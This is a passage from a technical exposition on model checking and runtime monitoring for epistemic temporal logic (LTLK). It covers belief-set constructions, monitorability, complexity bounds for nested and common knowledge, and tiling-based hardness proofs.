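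| q0 | {p} | q0 | {p} |
| q0 | {p,e} | q1 | {p} |
| q1 | {p} | q1 | {p} |
| q1 | {r} | q2 | {r} |
| q2 | {r} | q2 | {r} |

For P e, the general construction would add bits to these states, but the states already show whether an error has occurred. The model itself can therefore serve as the marking automaton, with mark 0 for q0 and mark 1 for q1 and q2.

**K_a P e.** Three states have eight subsets, but only three of these arise from observations that S4 can produce.

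| Belief set | After {p} | After {r} | K_a P e |
|---|---|---|---|
| {q0}, before the first observation | {q0, q1} | ∅ | false |
| {q0, q1} | {q0, q1} | {q2} | false |
| {q2} | ∅ | {q2} | true |

The empty set means that no trace of S4 has these observations. Combining the belief sets with the model gives a marking automaton with four reachable states:

- start: ({q0}, q0)
- healthy: ({q0, q1}, q0)
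- hidden: ({q0, q1}, q1)
- detected: ({q2}, q2)

Agent a cannot tell "healthy" from "hidden", because the belief set is the same in both. Only "detected" has mark 1.

The formula **F K_a P e** adds a guessed bit θ, which is always 1 in "detected". If θ is 0 in "hidden", the rule for until requires θ to be 0 at the next step too. The run therefore cannot move to "detected" and stays in "hidden" forever. But then it stays in q1, which is not accepting, so no accepting run has θ = 0 in "hidden".

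The implication e → F K_a P e is false exactly at the steps where e is true and θ is 0. The operator G adds another guessed bit for whether such a step is still to come. Every letter with e leads to "hidden", and no accepting run has θ = 0 there. The search therefore finds no counterexample, so S4 satisfies the requirement.

If q1 is also accepting, a run can stay in "hidden" forever with θ = 0, and the search returns the counterexample {p,e} {p}^ω, in which agent a sees only p. The belief sets are the same in both models, so a can infer the same things about past errors in each. The models differ only in whether r is certain to appear after an error.

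The bounded requirement G(e → F≤D K_a P e) can be checked without belief sets. It fails exactly when some trace with an error and some trace without one give the same observations until D steps after the error. The check deletes the states of M that have no accepting continuation and runs two copies of what remains, pairing only letters with equal observations. The first copy must make an error, which starts a counter, and the second must not make one. If the counter can reach D, the requirement fails. In S4 the counter can reach any D while the first copy stays in q1 and the second in q0. Bollig bases a polynomial-time procedure on this comparison.

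The comparison does not work for secrecy. A single lookalike without an error refutes detection, but refuting G ¬K_a P s requires showing that *every* trace with the same observations contains the secret. The algorithm can do this with a belief set, which covers all of those traces at once.

### Why states of the model are not enough

In S4, the current state determines whether an error has occurred. Bollig and colleagues give an example in which it does not. The model has three traces, and agent a sees r but not p:

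{p} ∅^ω + ∅ ∅^ω + {r,p} ∅^ω

After the second step, all three traces are in state q and stay there. An algorithm that stored only the model states that a considers possible would then have the set {q}, whatever a had observed.

| Observations | Compatible traces | Possible model states | Belief set for P p | K_a P p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ ∅ | {p} ∅^ω and ∅ ∅^ω | {q} | {(q, 1), (q, 0)} | false |
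| {r} ∅ | {r,p} ∅^ω | {q} | {(q, 1)} | true |

The algorithm would give the same answer in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them. Belief sets avoid this because they contain states of A_Pp, whose bit shows whether p has occurred. For K_r Y Y at2, which the robot's current positions were not enough to evaluate, each member of the belief set needs two extra bits, one for Y at2 and one for Y Y at2.

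Sets of model states are enough if ψ contains no past or knowledge operators, because the possible continuations then depend only on the current state. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* uses such sets in its algorithm, and its logics have no past operators.

### Knowledge about another agent's knowledge

To check K_a ψ where ψ contains K_b, the construction first builds the automaton for K_b, whose states contain b's belief sets. Agent a's belief sets then contain pairs of a possible system state and the belief set b would have in that case.

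The earlier example with the hidden fact h has two traces, w₀ and w₁. Agent b receives a signal at step 3 of w₁, and agent a never sees it. Let c_k and d_k be the states after k steps of w₀ and w₁. Leaving out the bits, the belief sets are:

| Step | b's belief set on w₀ | b's belief set on w₁ | a's belief set on both traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | {c₂, d₂} | {c₂, d₂} | {({c₂, d₂}, c₂), ({c₂, d₂}, d₂)} |
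| 3 | {c₃} | {d₃} | {({c₃}, c₃), ({d₃}, d₃)} |

At step 3, b's belief set has one member in each of the two pairs that a considers possible. Agent a therefore knows that b knows whether h holds, but does not know which pair is actual. At step 2, b's belief set has two members in each pair, so a knows that b does not know whether h holds.

Each further change of agent inside the formula requires another subset construction on the result of the previous one. The three states of S4 have 8 subsets, which gives up to 24 pairs of a belief set and a state. A set of 24 pairs has 2^24 subsets, or about 16.8 million.

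Nested knowledge of the same agent does not require nested belief sets. If agent a cannot tell two traces apart, K_a ξ has the same truth value on both. Bollig and colleagues therefore replace the inner K_a ξ with a new proposition. They keep a separate belief set for each knowledge operator and update the innermost first, so that its truth value is available to the next.

A future operator between the two knowledge operators makes this harder. K_a F K_a p is false if K_a p stays false forever on some continuation that agent a considers possible. Whether K_a p is true depends on what a would observe along that continuation, so the search for one has to update the inner belief set at every step. With two different agents, the replacement fails altogether, because traces that look the same to a may look different to b. At step 3 of the example, K_b h is true on w₁ and false on w₀, so no single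 truth value is correct for every trace that a considers possible.

*On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* removes the layers by enlarging the model. Each state of the new model combines a state of the old one with a belief set for every agent. If the formula does not nest the knowledge of different agents, an agent that sees only its own belief set in the new model knows as much as an agent with perfect recall in the old one. With deeper nesting, the procedure removes one layer this way and repeats the construction for the next.

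### The first proof of decidability

The construction always terminates, so model checking for LTLK is decidable. Engelhardt and colleagues report that Ron van der Meyden and Nikolay Shilov first proved this in 1999. Shilov, Garanina and Choe, who worked on the branching-time version of the problem, describe a proof that uses known results about logics of trees. It translates the problem into Chain Logic and then into the second-order logic of monadic successors.

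The finite histories of a model form an infinite tree in which every trace is a path. An agent with synchronous perfect recall confuses only histories of the same length, so expressing its knowledge in monadic second-order logic requires a relation between nodes at the same level of the tree. Doueneau-Tabot, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber observe that this is the indistinguishability relation of an agent that sees only how many steps have passed. With this relation, the logic is undecidable on trees if its formulas can quantify over arbitrary sets of nodes, but it remains decidable if they can quantify only over chains, which are sets of nodes on a single path. Chains are enough for LTLK because each trace is a path.

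Van der Meyden and Shilov also gave a direct algorithm for formulas with bounded nesting of knowledge operators. Its memory bound grew by one exponential with each nested operator, even when all the operators belonged to the same agent. Engelhardt and colleagues later showed that a single agent needs only one layer of sets. They start from an infinite system in which each agent directly observes everything it remembers, then look for a finite system that simulates it. For one agent with perfect recall, that finite system consists of states paired with belief sets.

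### Running the belief sets online

A belief-set automaton is deterministic and reads only what agent a observes, so it can run beside the real system as a monitor. After each observation, it moves to the next belief set, which shows whether agent a knows ψ. The monitor stores only the current set, using at most one bit per state of A_ψ, and can discard the observations. For S4 and P e, this gives a diagnoser that outputs 0 while it reads p and 1 from the first r on. A robot that stores the positions compatible with its readings so far is also running such a monitor.

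Bollig suggests running the monitor for P e, which detects errors, on the same stream of observations as one for Y^D H ¬e, which certifies that there was no error up to D steps ago. On S1, where r appears two steps after an error, exactly one of the monitors is positive at each step from step 3 on if D = 2. If D = 3, both can be positive at once. At the first r, for example, a knows that an error has occurred and that there was none up to three steps ago. If neither monitor is positive, a cannot yet tell whether there has been an error, or rule one out up to D steps ago.

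### True, false or unknown

Often the question for a monitor is whether the whole trace satisfies a formula φ, for example "no error ever occurs". The satisfaction relation evaluates φ at step 1, but the monitor has to answer at later steps. Bollig therefore uses

φ̂ = P(first ∧ φ)

where "first" stands for ¬Y true and holds only at step 1. At every step, φ̂ has the truth value that φ has at step 1. The monitor's verdict is

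- true if K_a φ̂ holds,
- false if K_a ¬φ̂ holds,
- unknown otherwise.

Bollig runs one belief-set automaton for φ̂ and another for ¬φ̂. Negation only swaps the marks, so the two belief sets always contain the same states and one automaton is enough. The verdict is "true" if all marks in the belief set are 1, "false" if all are 0, and "unknown" if both marks occur. An empty belief set means the model is wrong, and a monitor should report this instead of giving a verdict.

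Suppose a system has the traces {p}* {r} {p}^ω + {p}* {e} {p}^ω, where e is an error, and an observer sees everything. The verdict on the property G ¬e is "unknown" while the observer has seen only p. It becomes "false" if e appears. If r appears, it becomes "true", because the model allows no error after r. Without the model, the verdict could never become "true", since an error might still occur.

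Once the verdict is "true" or "false", it stays the same. If agent a knows φ̂, it will always know P φ̂, because knowledge of the past is permanent. Since φ̂ has the same truth value at every step, P φ̂ is equivalent to φ̂, so a will always know φ̂ too. The same argument applies to ¬φ̂. The verdict on a changing fact isn't guaranteed to be permanent. For example, the robot's monitor for K_r goal can switch from positive back to negative.

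### Monitorability

Every formula has a monitor, but the monitor may return "unknown" forever. A formula φ is monitorable for a model M and an agent a if every sequence of observations that the agent can make in M has a finite continuation, also possible in M, after which the monitor returns "true" or "false".

In the usual terminology, a finite sequence of observations is good if its verdict is "true", bad if it is "false", and ugly if neither verdict can follow any more. A formula is monitorable if no sequence is ugly. This guarantees that a verdict always remains possible, but not that one will be reached. F e is monitorable on S4, because r can follow any number of p's and makes the verdict "true". On the fault-free trace, however, r never occurs and the verdict remains "unknown" forever. On S2, where errors leave no sign, a sees only p and no continuation leads to a verdict, so every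 sequence is ugly for F e and the formula is not monitorable.

Bollig shows that monitorability can be decided by checking whether every reachable, nonempty belief set can lead to a nonempty one whose marks are all equal. On S4, the belief set after any number of p's contains both marks for F e, but r leads to a set with only 1s. Bollig and colleagues leave open the complexity of deciding monitorability for formulas with past operators, step bounds and no nesting of different agents' knowledge.

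### Monitoring without a model

Classical runtime verification is the special case in which the observer sees every proposition, φ contains no knowledge operators, and the model allows every trace. The observer then knows everything about the past and nothing about the future. The verdict is "true" if every continuation satisfies φ, and "false" if none does.

| Formula | Can the verdict become "true"? | Can it become "false"? | Monitorable? |
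|---|---|---|---|
| G p | no | yes, when p fails | yes |
| F p | yes, when p occurs | no | yes |
| p U r | yes, when r occurs in time | yes, when p fails before r | yes |
| F p ∨ G r | yes, when p occurs | no | yes |
| G F p | no | no | no |
| X p ∨ G F p | yes, if p is true at step 2 | no | no |

G p is a safety property, which means that every violation can be detected after finitely many steps. F p is a co-safety property, which means that every success can be detected after finitely many steps. Bollig shows that all safety and co-safety properties are monitorable. F p ∨ G r is neither, but it is monitorable because p can still occur after any finite sequence and make the formula true. G F p requires p to occur infinitely often, which no finite sequence can confirm or rule out. X p ∨ G F p receives the verdict "true" at step 2 if p is true there. Otherwise, its truth depends on G F p,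 so the verdict stays "unknown".

A more restrictive model can make an unmonitorable formula monitorable. When every trace is allowed, a monitor can never reach a verdict on G F r, but on S4 it can declare the formula true as soon as r appears, because r then continues forever. Hiding propositions can make a monitorable formula unmonitorable. In S2, an observer that sees e can confirm F e at the first error, but one that sees only p never can.

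## How memory and nested knowledge set the cost of checking

An agent with perfect recall can have exponentially more belief sets than the model has states, and each change of agent inside a formula adds another layer of sets. Some of the resulting computation may be due to the algorithm and some to the problem itself. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time*, by Laura Bozzelli, Bastien Maubert and Aniello Murano, determines how much the problem itself requires for almost every combination of logic and memory.

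Their results also cover CTLK and CTL*K, two branching-time relatives of LTLK that add K_a to CTL and CTL*. In CTL, each temporal operator comes with a quantifier over the possible continuations. EF p means that p is true at some point on at least one continuation, and AG p means that p is true at every point on every continuation. CTL* allows quantifiers and temporal operators in any combination, so it includes both LTL and CTL.

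### Alternation depth

Alternation depth measures how often a formula switches from one agent's knowledge to another's. Each path from the outermost operator down to a basic fact gives a list of the agents whose knowledge operators lie on it, with consecutive operators of the same agent counted once. The alternation depth is the length of the longest list. Negations and temporal operators don't affect the depth.

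| Formula | Agents on the longest path | Alternation depth | Memory for the check under perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(e → F K_a P e) | a | 1 | polynomial |
| G(e → F (K_a₁ P e ∨ K_a₂ P e)) | a₁, or a₂ | 1 | polynomial |
| K_a F ¬K_a p | a, a | 1 | polynomial |
| K_a W_b h ∧ ¬W_a h | a, b | 2 | exponential |
| K_a ¬K_b K_a p | a, b, a | 3 | doubly exponential |
| (K_b K_a)^n p | b, a, …, b, a | 2n | (2n − 1)-fold exponential |

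Adding a second observer does not increase the depth unless one observer's knowledge operator is inside the other's. The bounds in the last column are for formulas without past operators. One extra bit in the model can record whether an error has occurred, so the formula no longer needs P e, but checking formulas that freely combine past and future operators can require exponential memory even at depth 1.

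### Model checking with and without memory

The table gives the results of Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano. Formulas may include common knowledge, except in the row for alternation depth k.

| What the agents remember | CTLK | LTLK | CTL*K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | PTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Current observation and clock | PH-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
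| Perfect recall, alternation depth at most k | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete |
| Perfect recall, with common knowledge | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Synchronous perfect recall, no learning | PH-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Asynchronous perfect recall, no learning | open | open | open |

Here k is at least 1, and 0-EXPSPACE is PSPACE. PH is the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes between PTIME and PSPACE. Each level corresponds to deciding statements of the form "for all x there is a y such that for all z …" with a fixed number of switches between "for all" and "there is". A PH-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PH. Nobody knows whether PH is smaller than PSPACE.

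Model checking LTL alone is already PSPACE-complete, and it stays PSPACE-complete when knowledge is added without memory or with perfect recall at depth 1. Model checking CTL alone is easier, but perfect recall raises CTLK from PTIME to PSPACE at depth 1. From depth 2 on, the complexity depends on how deeply knowledge is nested and is the same for all three logics. Whether agents with perfect recall have a clock doesn't affect the complexity.

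### How the algorithm saves one exponential

For twenty years, the best known algorithm for LTLK needed k-fold exponential memory at depth k. A newer algorithm needs only (k − 1)-fold exponential memory because it never stores the last layer of belief sets in full.

At depth 1, the robot on its track, modeled as a Kripke structure with 16 states, has up to 16 · 2^16 pairs of a state and a belief set, or about a million. But a search for a counterexample needs to store only the current pair and one saved pair, each of which takes 4 bits for the state and 16 for the belief set. The algorithm guesses the trace step by step and updates the belief set as it goes. At some step it guesses that the repeating part begins, saves the current pair, and later checks that it has returned to that pair.

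The search also needs a length limit. If a counterexample exists, there is one whose beginning and repeating part each have fewer than N · 2^(AN + ℓ) steps, where N is the number of states, A the number of agents and ℓ the size of the formula. For the robot and a formula of size 5, the limit is 2^25, or about 34 million steps, which takes a 25-bit counter. The search and its counter fit in polynomial memory. Guessing does not change the complexity class, because Walter Savitch showed in 1970 how to eliminate guesses while at most squaring the memory.

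For more deeply nested formulas, the algorithm removes one layer of knowledge per round, and each round makes the model exponentially larger. With two agents, a model of 3 states grows to at most 3 · 2^6 = 192 states after one round and 192 · 2^384, or about 8 × 10^117, after two. For a formula of depth 2, the algorithm builds the 192 states and explores the second round on the fly, using 392 bits to store its current position. For depth 3, it would have to build the second round in full.

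### Why no algorithm can do much better

The matching lower bound uses a puzzle in which square tiles with coloured edges must fill a grid so that touching edges have the same colour. The first tile is given, and another given tile must appear somewhere in the last row. The grid can have any number of rows, but the width of each row is fixed at a tower of k twos with n at the top. Deciding whether a solution exists is k-EXPSPACE-complete. Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano translate each puzzle into a model of polynomial size and a formula of alternation depth k + 1.

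A trace of the model lists the tiles row by row, each with its column number. Neighbours in a row are easy to compare, but a tile and the one above it are far apart in the trace, and a small automaton cannot store a whole row.

Knowledge operators make the comparison possible. Hidden markers on the trace pick out two tiles in adjacent rows and one bit in each tile's column number. Both agents see the tiles and numbers, but only a₁ sees the tile markers and only a₂ sees the bit markers. Because a₂ can't see which tiles are marked, K_a₂ ranges over every choice of two tiles. A K_a₁ inside it keeps those tiles fixed and ranges over every choice of bits. Together, the operators can express that any two tiles in adjacent rows whose column numbers agree in every bit must have matching edges.

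When k = 1, column numbers have n bits, and the model can count to n. When k = 2, they have 2^n bits, which is too many for the model to count, so each bit is paired with its own n-bit position. For example, when n = 2, a row has 16 tiles, and column number 14 is 0111 with the lowest bit first. Writing positions the same way, the trace contains 0 at position 00, 1 at 10, 1 at 01 and 1 at 11. Comparing the positions takes one more switch between the agents. Each further exponential in the width requires another switch, and two agents are always enough because they can alternate.

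### Common knowledge

A group G has common knowledge of φ, written C_G φ, if everyone in G knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Equivalently, φ is true at every point that can be reached from the current one by a chain of steps, each between two points that some member of G cannot tell apart. If G has only one agent, the chain reaches only points which that agent cannot tell apart from the current one, so common knowledge is the same as knowledge.

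In *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, Cohen and Lomuscio use an example in which a sender a transmits a bit to a receiver b, and the channel delivers it either immediately or one step late. One step after receiving the bit, b knows that a knows it has arrived. It takes n steps after receipt for n layers of this knowledge, written (K_b K_a)^n, to hold. Common knowledge would require this for every n, so it never arises, even though the bit is never more than one step late.

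Van der Meyden and Shilov proved that adding common knowledge makes LTLK undecidable when there are at least two agents with perfect recall. This is because a chain of indistinguishable traces can be long enough to encode an entire computation. Each trace up to step m can describe two configurations of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, on a tape of m cells. Agent a sees one configuration and agent b sees the other. The model allows only pairs in which b's configuration either equals a's or comes directly after it. A finite automaton can check this because one step changes the tape only near the machine's head.

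Suppose the computation starts c₁, c₂, c₃. Agent b cannot tell the pair (c₁, c₂) from (c₂, c₂), and a cannot tell (c₂, c₂) from (c₂, c₃). Continuing in this way, the chain runs through the whole computation. It can also run backwards, but since the machine is deterministic, this never leads to a halt that the forward computation would miss. The formula

G(start → C_{a,b} ¬halted)

where "start" marks traces whose first configuration is the machine's starting one, is therefore true exactly when the machine does not halt on a tape of any length. An algorithm that could check this formula would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can.

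The argument depends on G to cover tapes of every length. Without U, and therefore F and G, a formula can refer only to as many future steps as it has nested X operators. Model checking with common knowledge is then PSPACE-complete, even under perfect recall.

### Systems in which common knowledge stays affordable

Nested knowledge takes more computation to check because traces that look the same to agent a may leave agent b with different belief sets. In some systems, a single record serves all agents, so neither nesting nor common knowledge adds a layer.

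Under clock semantics, that record is the set of states the system can be in after the current number of steps. The set is the same for every agent, and each agent narrows it down with its own current observation. Engelhardt and colleagues use this shared set to check LTLK with common knowledge in PSPACE.

They obtain the same bound for perfect recall in systems where agents communicate only by synchronous broadcast, meaning that everyone receives each message at the same time. In bridge, for example, each player holds private cards, while all bids and plays are public. Computer processors that watch a shared bus for each other's messages also communicate this way. Agents can update their private information using only what they already see and the new broadcast, and their updates cannot affect anyone else's private information.

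The shared record in this case lists, for each possible initial state, the current states compatible with the broadcasts so far. Similarly, in bridge, switching from one player's point of view to another's changes which deals are possible but not the public bidding. With 10 initial states and 100 states in total, the record takes 1,000 bits, no matter how deeply knowledge is nested in the formula.

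Synchronous perfect recall also becomes feasible to check if no agent ever learns. Two histories then look the same to an agent exactly when they have the same length and began in states that looked the same to it. For each initial state, Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano record which states the system could have reached by now. This record takes at most N² bits for a system with N states. Few practical systems meet the condition, since everything an agent observes has to follow from its first observation and the clock. A robot that learns anything new about its position from its sensors does not meet it.

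Without a clock, the shared record is lost, because two histories that look the same to a may contain different numbers of events visible to b. Checking common knowledge with asynchronous perfect recall and no learning could still prove undecidable. For formulas without common knowledge, the general upper bound of (k − 1)-EXPSPACE applies, but nobody has shown that the problem is that hard.

### Small formulas and large models

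In practice, formulas tend to have a few operators, while models tend to have millions of states. LTL suits this well because the time to check a formula grows linearly with the size of the model and exponentially only with the size of the formula. This difference isn't visible from PSPACE-completeness, which is stated in terms of the combined size of the model and the formula.

Checking knowledge under observational semantics also takes polynomial time in the size of the model when the formula is fixed. With perfect recall, checking a fixed formula can be harder, even for one agent. Engelhardt and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-hard in the size of the model for at least one formula.

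Checking a secrecy property can be hard even when the formula is fixed and has only three operators. Take a nondeterministic finite automaton that can read every letter in every state, and suppose agent a sees the letters but not the states. The formula G ¬K_a rejecting means that a never knows the automaton to be in a rejecting state. It is true if and only if every nonempty word can lead to an accepting state. Deciding whether an automaton accepts every word is PSPACE-complete, because the shortest word it rejects can be exponentially long.

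At greater depths, the high memory use again comes from the size of the model. In the tiling proof, the formula is the same for all puzzles with a given k, so even a fixed formula of depth 2 can require exponential memory as the model grows.

Clock semantics lies in between. A system might start in one of three separate cycles, which have 3, 5 and 7 states. At each step, an agent that sees only the clock considers one position in each cycle possible. There are only 15 states, but the combination of positions repeats only after 105 steps, and by then every combination has occurred. If some positions in each cycle stand for "true" and the rest for "false", these combinations cover all truth assignments to three variables. Engelhardt and colleagues use cycles like these to find, for each level of the polynomial hierarchy, a fixed formula that is hard for that level.

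For branching time under clock semantics, *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2010) gives separate bounds for the size of the formula and the size of the model. If the model is fixed, checking CTLK needs only logarithmic memory in the size of the formula, compared with polynomial memory for LTLK. The known bounds in the size of the model are the same for both. Formulas whose only temporal operators are EX and EF, which also cover AX and AG through negation, have a lower bound in the size of the model. They can be checked in polynomial time with access to a solver for NP problems, such as a SAT solver. This fragment includes safety requirements like "on every continuation, agent a never knows the secret".

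### A corrected result for CTLK with a clock

Huang and van der Meyden also announced that model checking CTLK under clock semantics is PSPACE-complete. The conference version of *The Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano, 2019) repeated this claim, and the 2024 version withdraws it. The PSPACE upper bound stands, but the hardness proof shows only that the problem is hard for each level of the polynomial hierarchy, not for PSPACE, as van der Meyden confirmed to Bozzelli et al.

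The gap is in the size of the cycles. A statement with k blocks of quantifiers needs cycles whose lengths are products of up to k primes, and the model for a statement of length L grows roughly like L^(2k+1). This growth is polynomial for fixed k, but proving PSPACE-hardness this way would require a polynomial bound even when k grows with the statement. The gap doesn't affect LTLK, because LTL is PSPACE-hard even without knowledge operators. The same argument doesn't work for CTL with knowledge operators, because CTL alone is in PTIME.

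### Past-time formulas that avoid the tower

Some formulas are easier to check than their alternation depth suggests. Cohen and Lomuscio assume synchronous perfect recall and study formulas whose only temporal operators refer to the past. They check whether such a formula is true at every step of every trace, so G is implicit. In a positive formula, negation applies only to basic facts, and the other operators are "and", "or", K_a, H and Y. A negative formula has "a considers it possible that" in place of K_a, and P in place of H.

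For a system with N states and a formula of length ℓ, not counting negations, they prove these bounds on the running time:

| Formula | Time | Growth with the system, for a fixed formula |
|---|---|---|
| positive | N^(2ℓ) | polynomial |
| negative | 2^(2N^(ℓ+1)) | exponential |

Neither bound depends on the number of agents whose knowledge the formula nests. In the message example, the system has 6 states, and the claim that one further step is enough for K_b K_a is a positive formula. The new bound is 6^12, or about 2 billion, while the older algorithms need at least 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19. For (K_b K_a)², the new bound is about 10^14, while the older algorithms need at least 2^(2^(2^(2^6))).

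Positive formulas are easier to check because a few traces are enough to show that one fails. A counterexample to K_b K_a p consists of the actual trace, a second trace that looks the same to b, and a third trace that looks the same to a as the second but on which p is false. The algorithm can find all three by running copies of the system side by side, just as two copies are enough to check bounded detection, so it needs no belief sets. A negative formula fails only if *every* trace that looks the same has some property, and checking this requires one subset construction.

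Cohen and Lomuscio extend this to arbitrary past-time formulas. They define alternation depth differently, as the number of switches between "considers possible" and negation, counted from the inside out. This depth equals the number of subset constructions and never exceeds the nesting depth of the knowledge operators. Operators such as P that don't involve knowledge do not add to it. The complexity of checking bounded detection, G(Y^D e → K_a P e), therefore stays polynomial in the size of the system.

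These bounds are consistent with the tiling result. The tiling formulas place a knowledge operator to the left of an implication at each level, as in "if a₁ knows that the numbers agree, then the colours match", which amounts to a negation at each level. This alternation of knowledge and negation, more than the number of agents in a row, is why the formulas take so much computation to check.

### Validity has a different price list

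Before using a principle as an axiom, one has to know that it is valid, not just true in a given model. Halpern and Vardi classified the complexity of validity for 96 logics, 48 of which use linear time. Halpern and colleagues list the results for these 48, where d is the alternation depth.

| Assumptions | One agent | Several agents | Several agents, common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither perfect recall nor no learning | PSPACE | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
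| Perfect recall | doubly exponential time | (d + 1)-fold exponential time | highly undecidable |
| No learning, no unique initial state | EXPSPACE | d-fold exponential memory | highly undecidable |
| No learning, unique initial state, perfect recall, not synchronous | EXPSPACE | highly undecidable | highly undecidable |
| No learning, unique initial state, neither perfect recall nor synchrony | EXPSPACE | undecidable | undecidable |
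| No learning, unique initial state, synchronous | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |

The second row covers only agents that can learn. "Highly undecidable" refers to the class Π¹₁, which is far beyond the halting problem. In the rows marked "undecidable", a search can eventually detect any invalid formula, but no search can confirm every valid one.

For one agent with perfect recall, deciding whether a formula is valid takes doubly exponential time, while checking it against a given model takes polynomial memory. A tool that checks one model therefore cannot replace a proof about all systems, and the time and memory needed for one task are a poor guide to what the other needs.

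The no-learning assumption affects the two problems in opposite ways. To decide validity, an algorithm checks whether some system makes the formula false, and no learning is an extra condition on that system. With several agents, this condition links many infinite runs, and a formula can encode long computations using these links. Without assumptions about memory or learning, validity for several agents is in PSPACE. Assuming no learning makes it nonelementary or undecidable, except in synchronous systems with a unique initial state, where all agents know the same things and the problem reduces to the single-agent case.

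In model checking, the system is part of the input, so considering only systems without learning removes some inputs and cannot make the problem harder. For synchronous perfect recall, this restriction takes the problem from nonelementary, or from undecidable with common knowledge, to PSPACE.

### Choosing a fragment that a project can afford

The designer usually has some freedom in how to write the requirement and which kind of memory to assume. The table lists common requirements and, for each, the suitable treatment that takes the least computation to check.

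| Requirement | Treatment | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A controller acts on what its current input implies | observational semantics, any nesting, common knowledge allowed | PSPACE; polynomial time in the model for a fixed formula |
| A controller also uses a round counter | clock semantics, any nesting, common knowledge allowed | PSPACE; can be hard in the size of the model |
| A monitor with a full log detects every fault within D steps | positive knowledge of a past event | polynomial time in the model |
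| An eavesdropper with a full log never learns a secret | depth 1 | PSPACE; exponentially many belief sets in the worst case |
| At least one of several observers eventually detects a fault | depth 1, with the knowledge operators side by side | PSPACE |
| The receiver knows that the sender knows of the delivery | positive past-time formula | polynomial time in the model |
| One agent will eventually know that another does not know a fact | depth 2 | EXPSPACE |
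| A group with full logs has common knowledge | broadcast system, or no learning with a clock | PSPACE; undecidable in general |

If the requirement does not fit a row that is practical to check, a check that assumes less memory may still settle it. When every knowledge operator, including common knowledge, is under an even number of negations, a formula that holds under clock semantics also holds under synchronous perfect recall. A designer can therefore run the PSPACE check first and turn to belief sets only if it fails. To show that a group lacks common knowledge of φ at some point, it is enough to show that one level of nested knowledge is missing, such as K_a K_b φ, which a formula of depth 2 can express.

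## What richer languages can express and what they cost

Checking an LTLK formula with only future operators under synchronous perfect recall takes polynomial memory at alternation depth 1, and one more exponential for each further level. But this language cannot express, for example, that a rejected applicant knows what would have led to an offer. Of the extensions that can express such requirements, some are no harder to check, some add an exponential to the complexity, and some make model checking undecidable.

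### Past operators and time bounds

Future operators cannot refer to what has already happened. Consider the earlier traces {p} ∅^ω, ∅ ∅^ω and {r,p} ∅^ω, where agent a sees r but not p. They are identical from step 2 on, so a formula with only X and U has the same truth value at step 2 of all three. Adding K_a doesn't change this, because if ψ has the same value on all three traces, so does K_a ψ. But K_a P p, which uses the past operator P, is true at step 2 of the third trace only.

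An extra bit in the model can replace P p, but each such bit can double the model's size, so this works best when a formula refers to only a few past events.

Bollig and colleagues study LTLK with past operators and time bounds. They write the bounds in binary, so a deadline of one million steps takes 20 digits instead of a million nested X operators. In their logic, a bounded future operator refers to the first time something happens, so F[3,5] alarm requires the first alarm to come three to five steps from now. If alarms come after one step and after four, the formula is false.

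Bounded past operators refer to the most recent occurrence of an event. Suppose an observer has to certify that no error occurred five or more steps ago. If errors occurred ten steps ago and one step ago, P≥5 e is false despite the earlier error, because the most recent error is one step old. Bollig and colleagues therefore use P≥5 (e ∧ ¬Y P e), where the formula in brackets is true only at the first error.

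Model checking for this logic is EXPSPACE-complete at alternation depth 1. It is EXPSPACE-hard even when the formulas have one agent, one knowledge operator and no time bounds, and all the model's states are accepting.

The extra memory stores the belief sets, whose members have to record which past subformulas are true. Twenty independent past subformulas give 2^20 possible records, so the belief set can take about a million bits for each state of the model. A past operator with a bound of one million can have a similar effect, because the record then includes a counter. The growth comes from the formula, so a requirement with a single P e at most doubles the size of the belief set.

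### Why one knowledge operator is enough for EXPSPACE

The hardness proof again uses a tiling puzzle, now with rows of width 2^m and specified tiles in the bottom-left and top-right corners. Deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is EXPSPACE-complete.

A trace lists the rows from the bottom up, using m steps for the bits of each column number and one step for the tile. After the last row, the symbol # repeats forever. A tile and the one above it are 2^m · (m + 1) steps apart, which is about 22 million steps for m = 20, so a formula that used one X for each step between them would be far too long.

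Bollig and colleagues instead add two hidden tags, L and U. Each may mark at most one tile on a trace, and the model allows every placement. Agent a sees everything except the tags. By the first #, it has seen the whole grid, so the traces it cannot tell apart at that step differ only in where the tags are. A knowledge operator at that step therefore ranges over every choice of two tiles. The formula there is

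K_a(Pair → Good)

where Pair means that U marks the first tile after L with the same column number, and Good means that the touching edges of the two tagged tiles have the same colour. If some tile does not match the one above it, placing the tags on these two tiles makes Pair true and Good false, so the whole formula is false. If all tiles match the ones above them, it is true.

Pair and Good need past operators because the agent considers them at the end of the grid. Comparing two column numbers takes one condition for each bit i, namely that bit i of the current tile's number is 1 if and only if P(L ∧ bit i is 1). This takes only m conditions for 2^m columns. Other parts of the formula check the corners, the numbering and the rows. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some trace satisfies the whole formula, so the model satisfies the negated formula exactly when there is no solution.

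The tiling proof for future-only formulas needed two agents and alternation depth 2 to show EXPSPACE-hardness. It used one knowledge operator to choose the tiles and another to compare the bits. With past operators, the comparison fits inside a single knowledge operator. Bollig and colleagues leave open how the complexity grows at greater depths.

The "first time" reading of the bounds also keeps the complexity of model checking lower. Under the usual reading, F[d,d] p means that p is true exactly d steps from now, whether or not it is true earlier. A short formula can then compare steps that are exponentially far apart, and model checking is EXPSPACE-complete even without past or knowledge operators. Bollig and colleagues conjecture that adding past operators and knowledge at depth 1 to that logic would make model checking 2-EXPSPACE-complete.

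### Real-valued time

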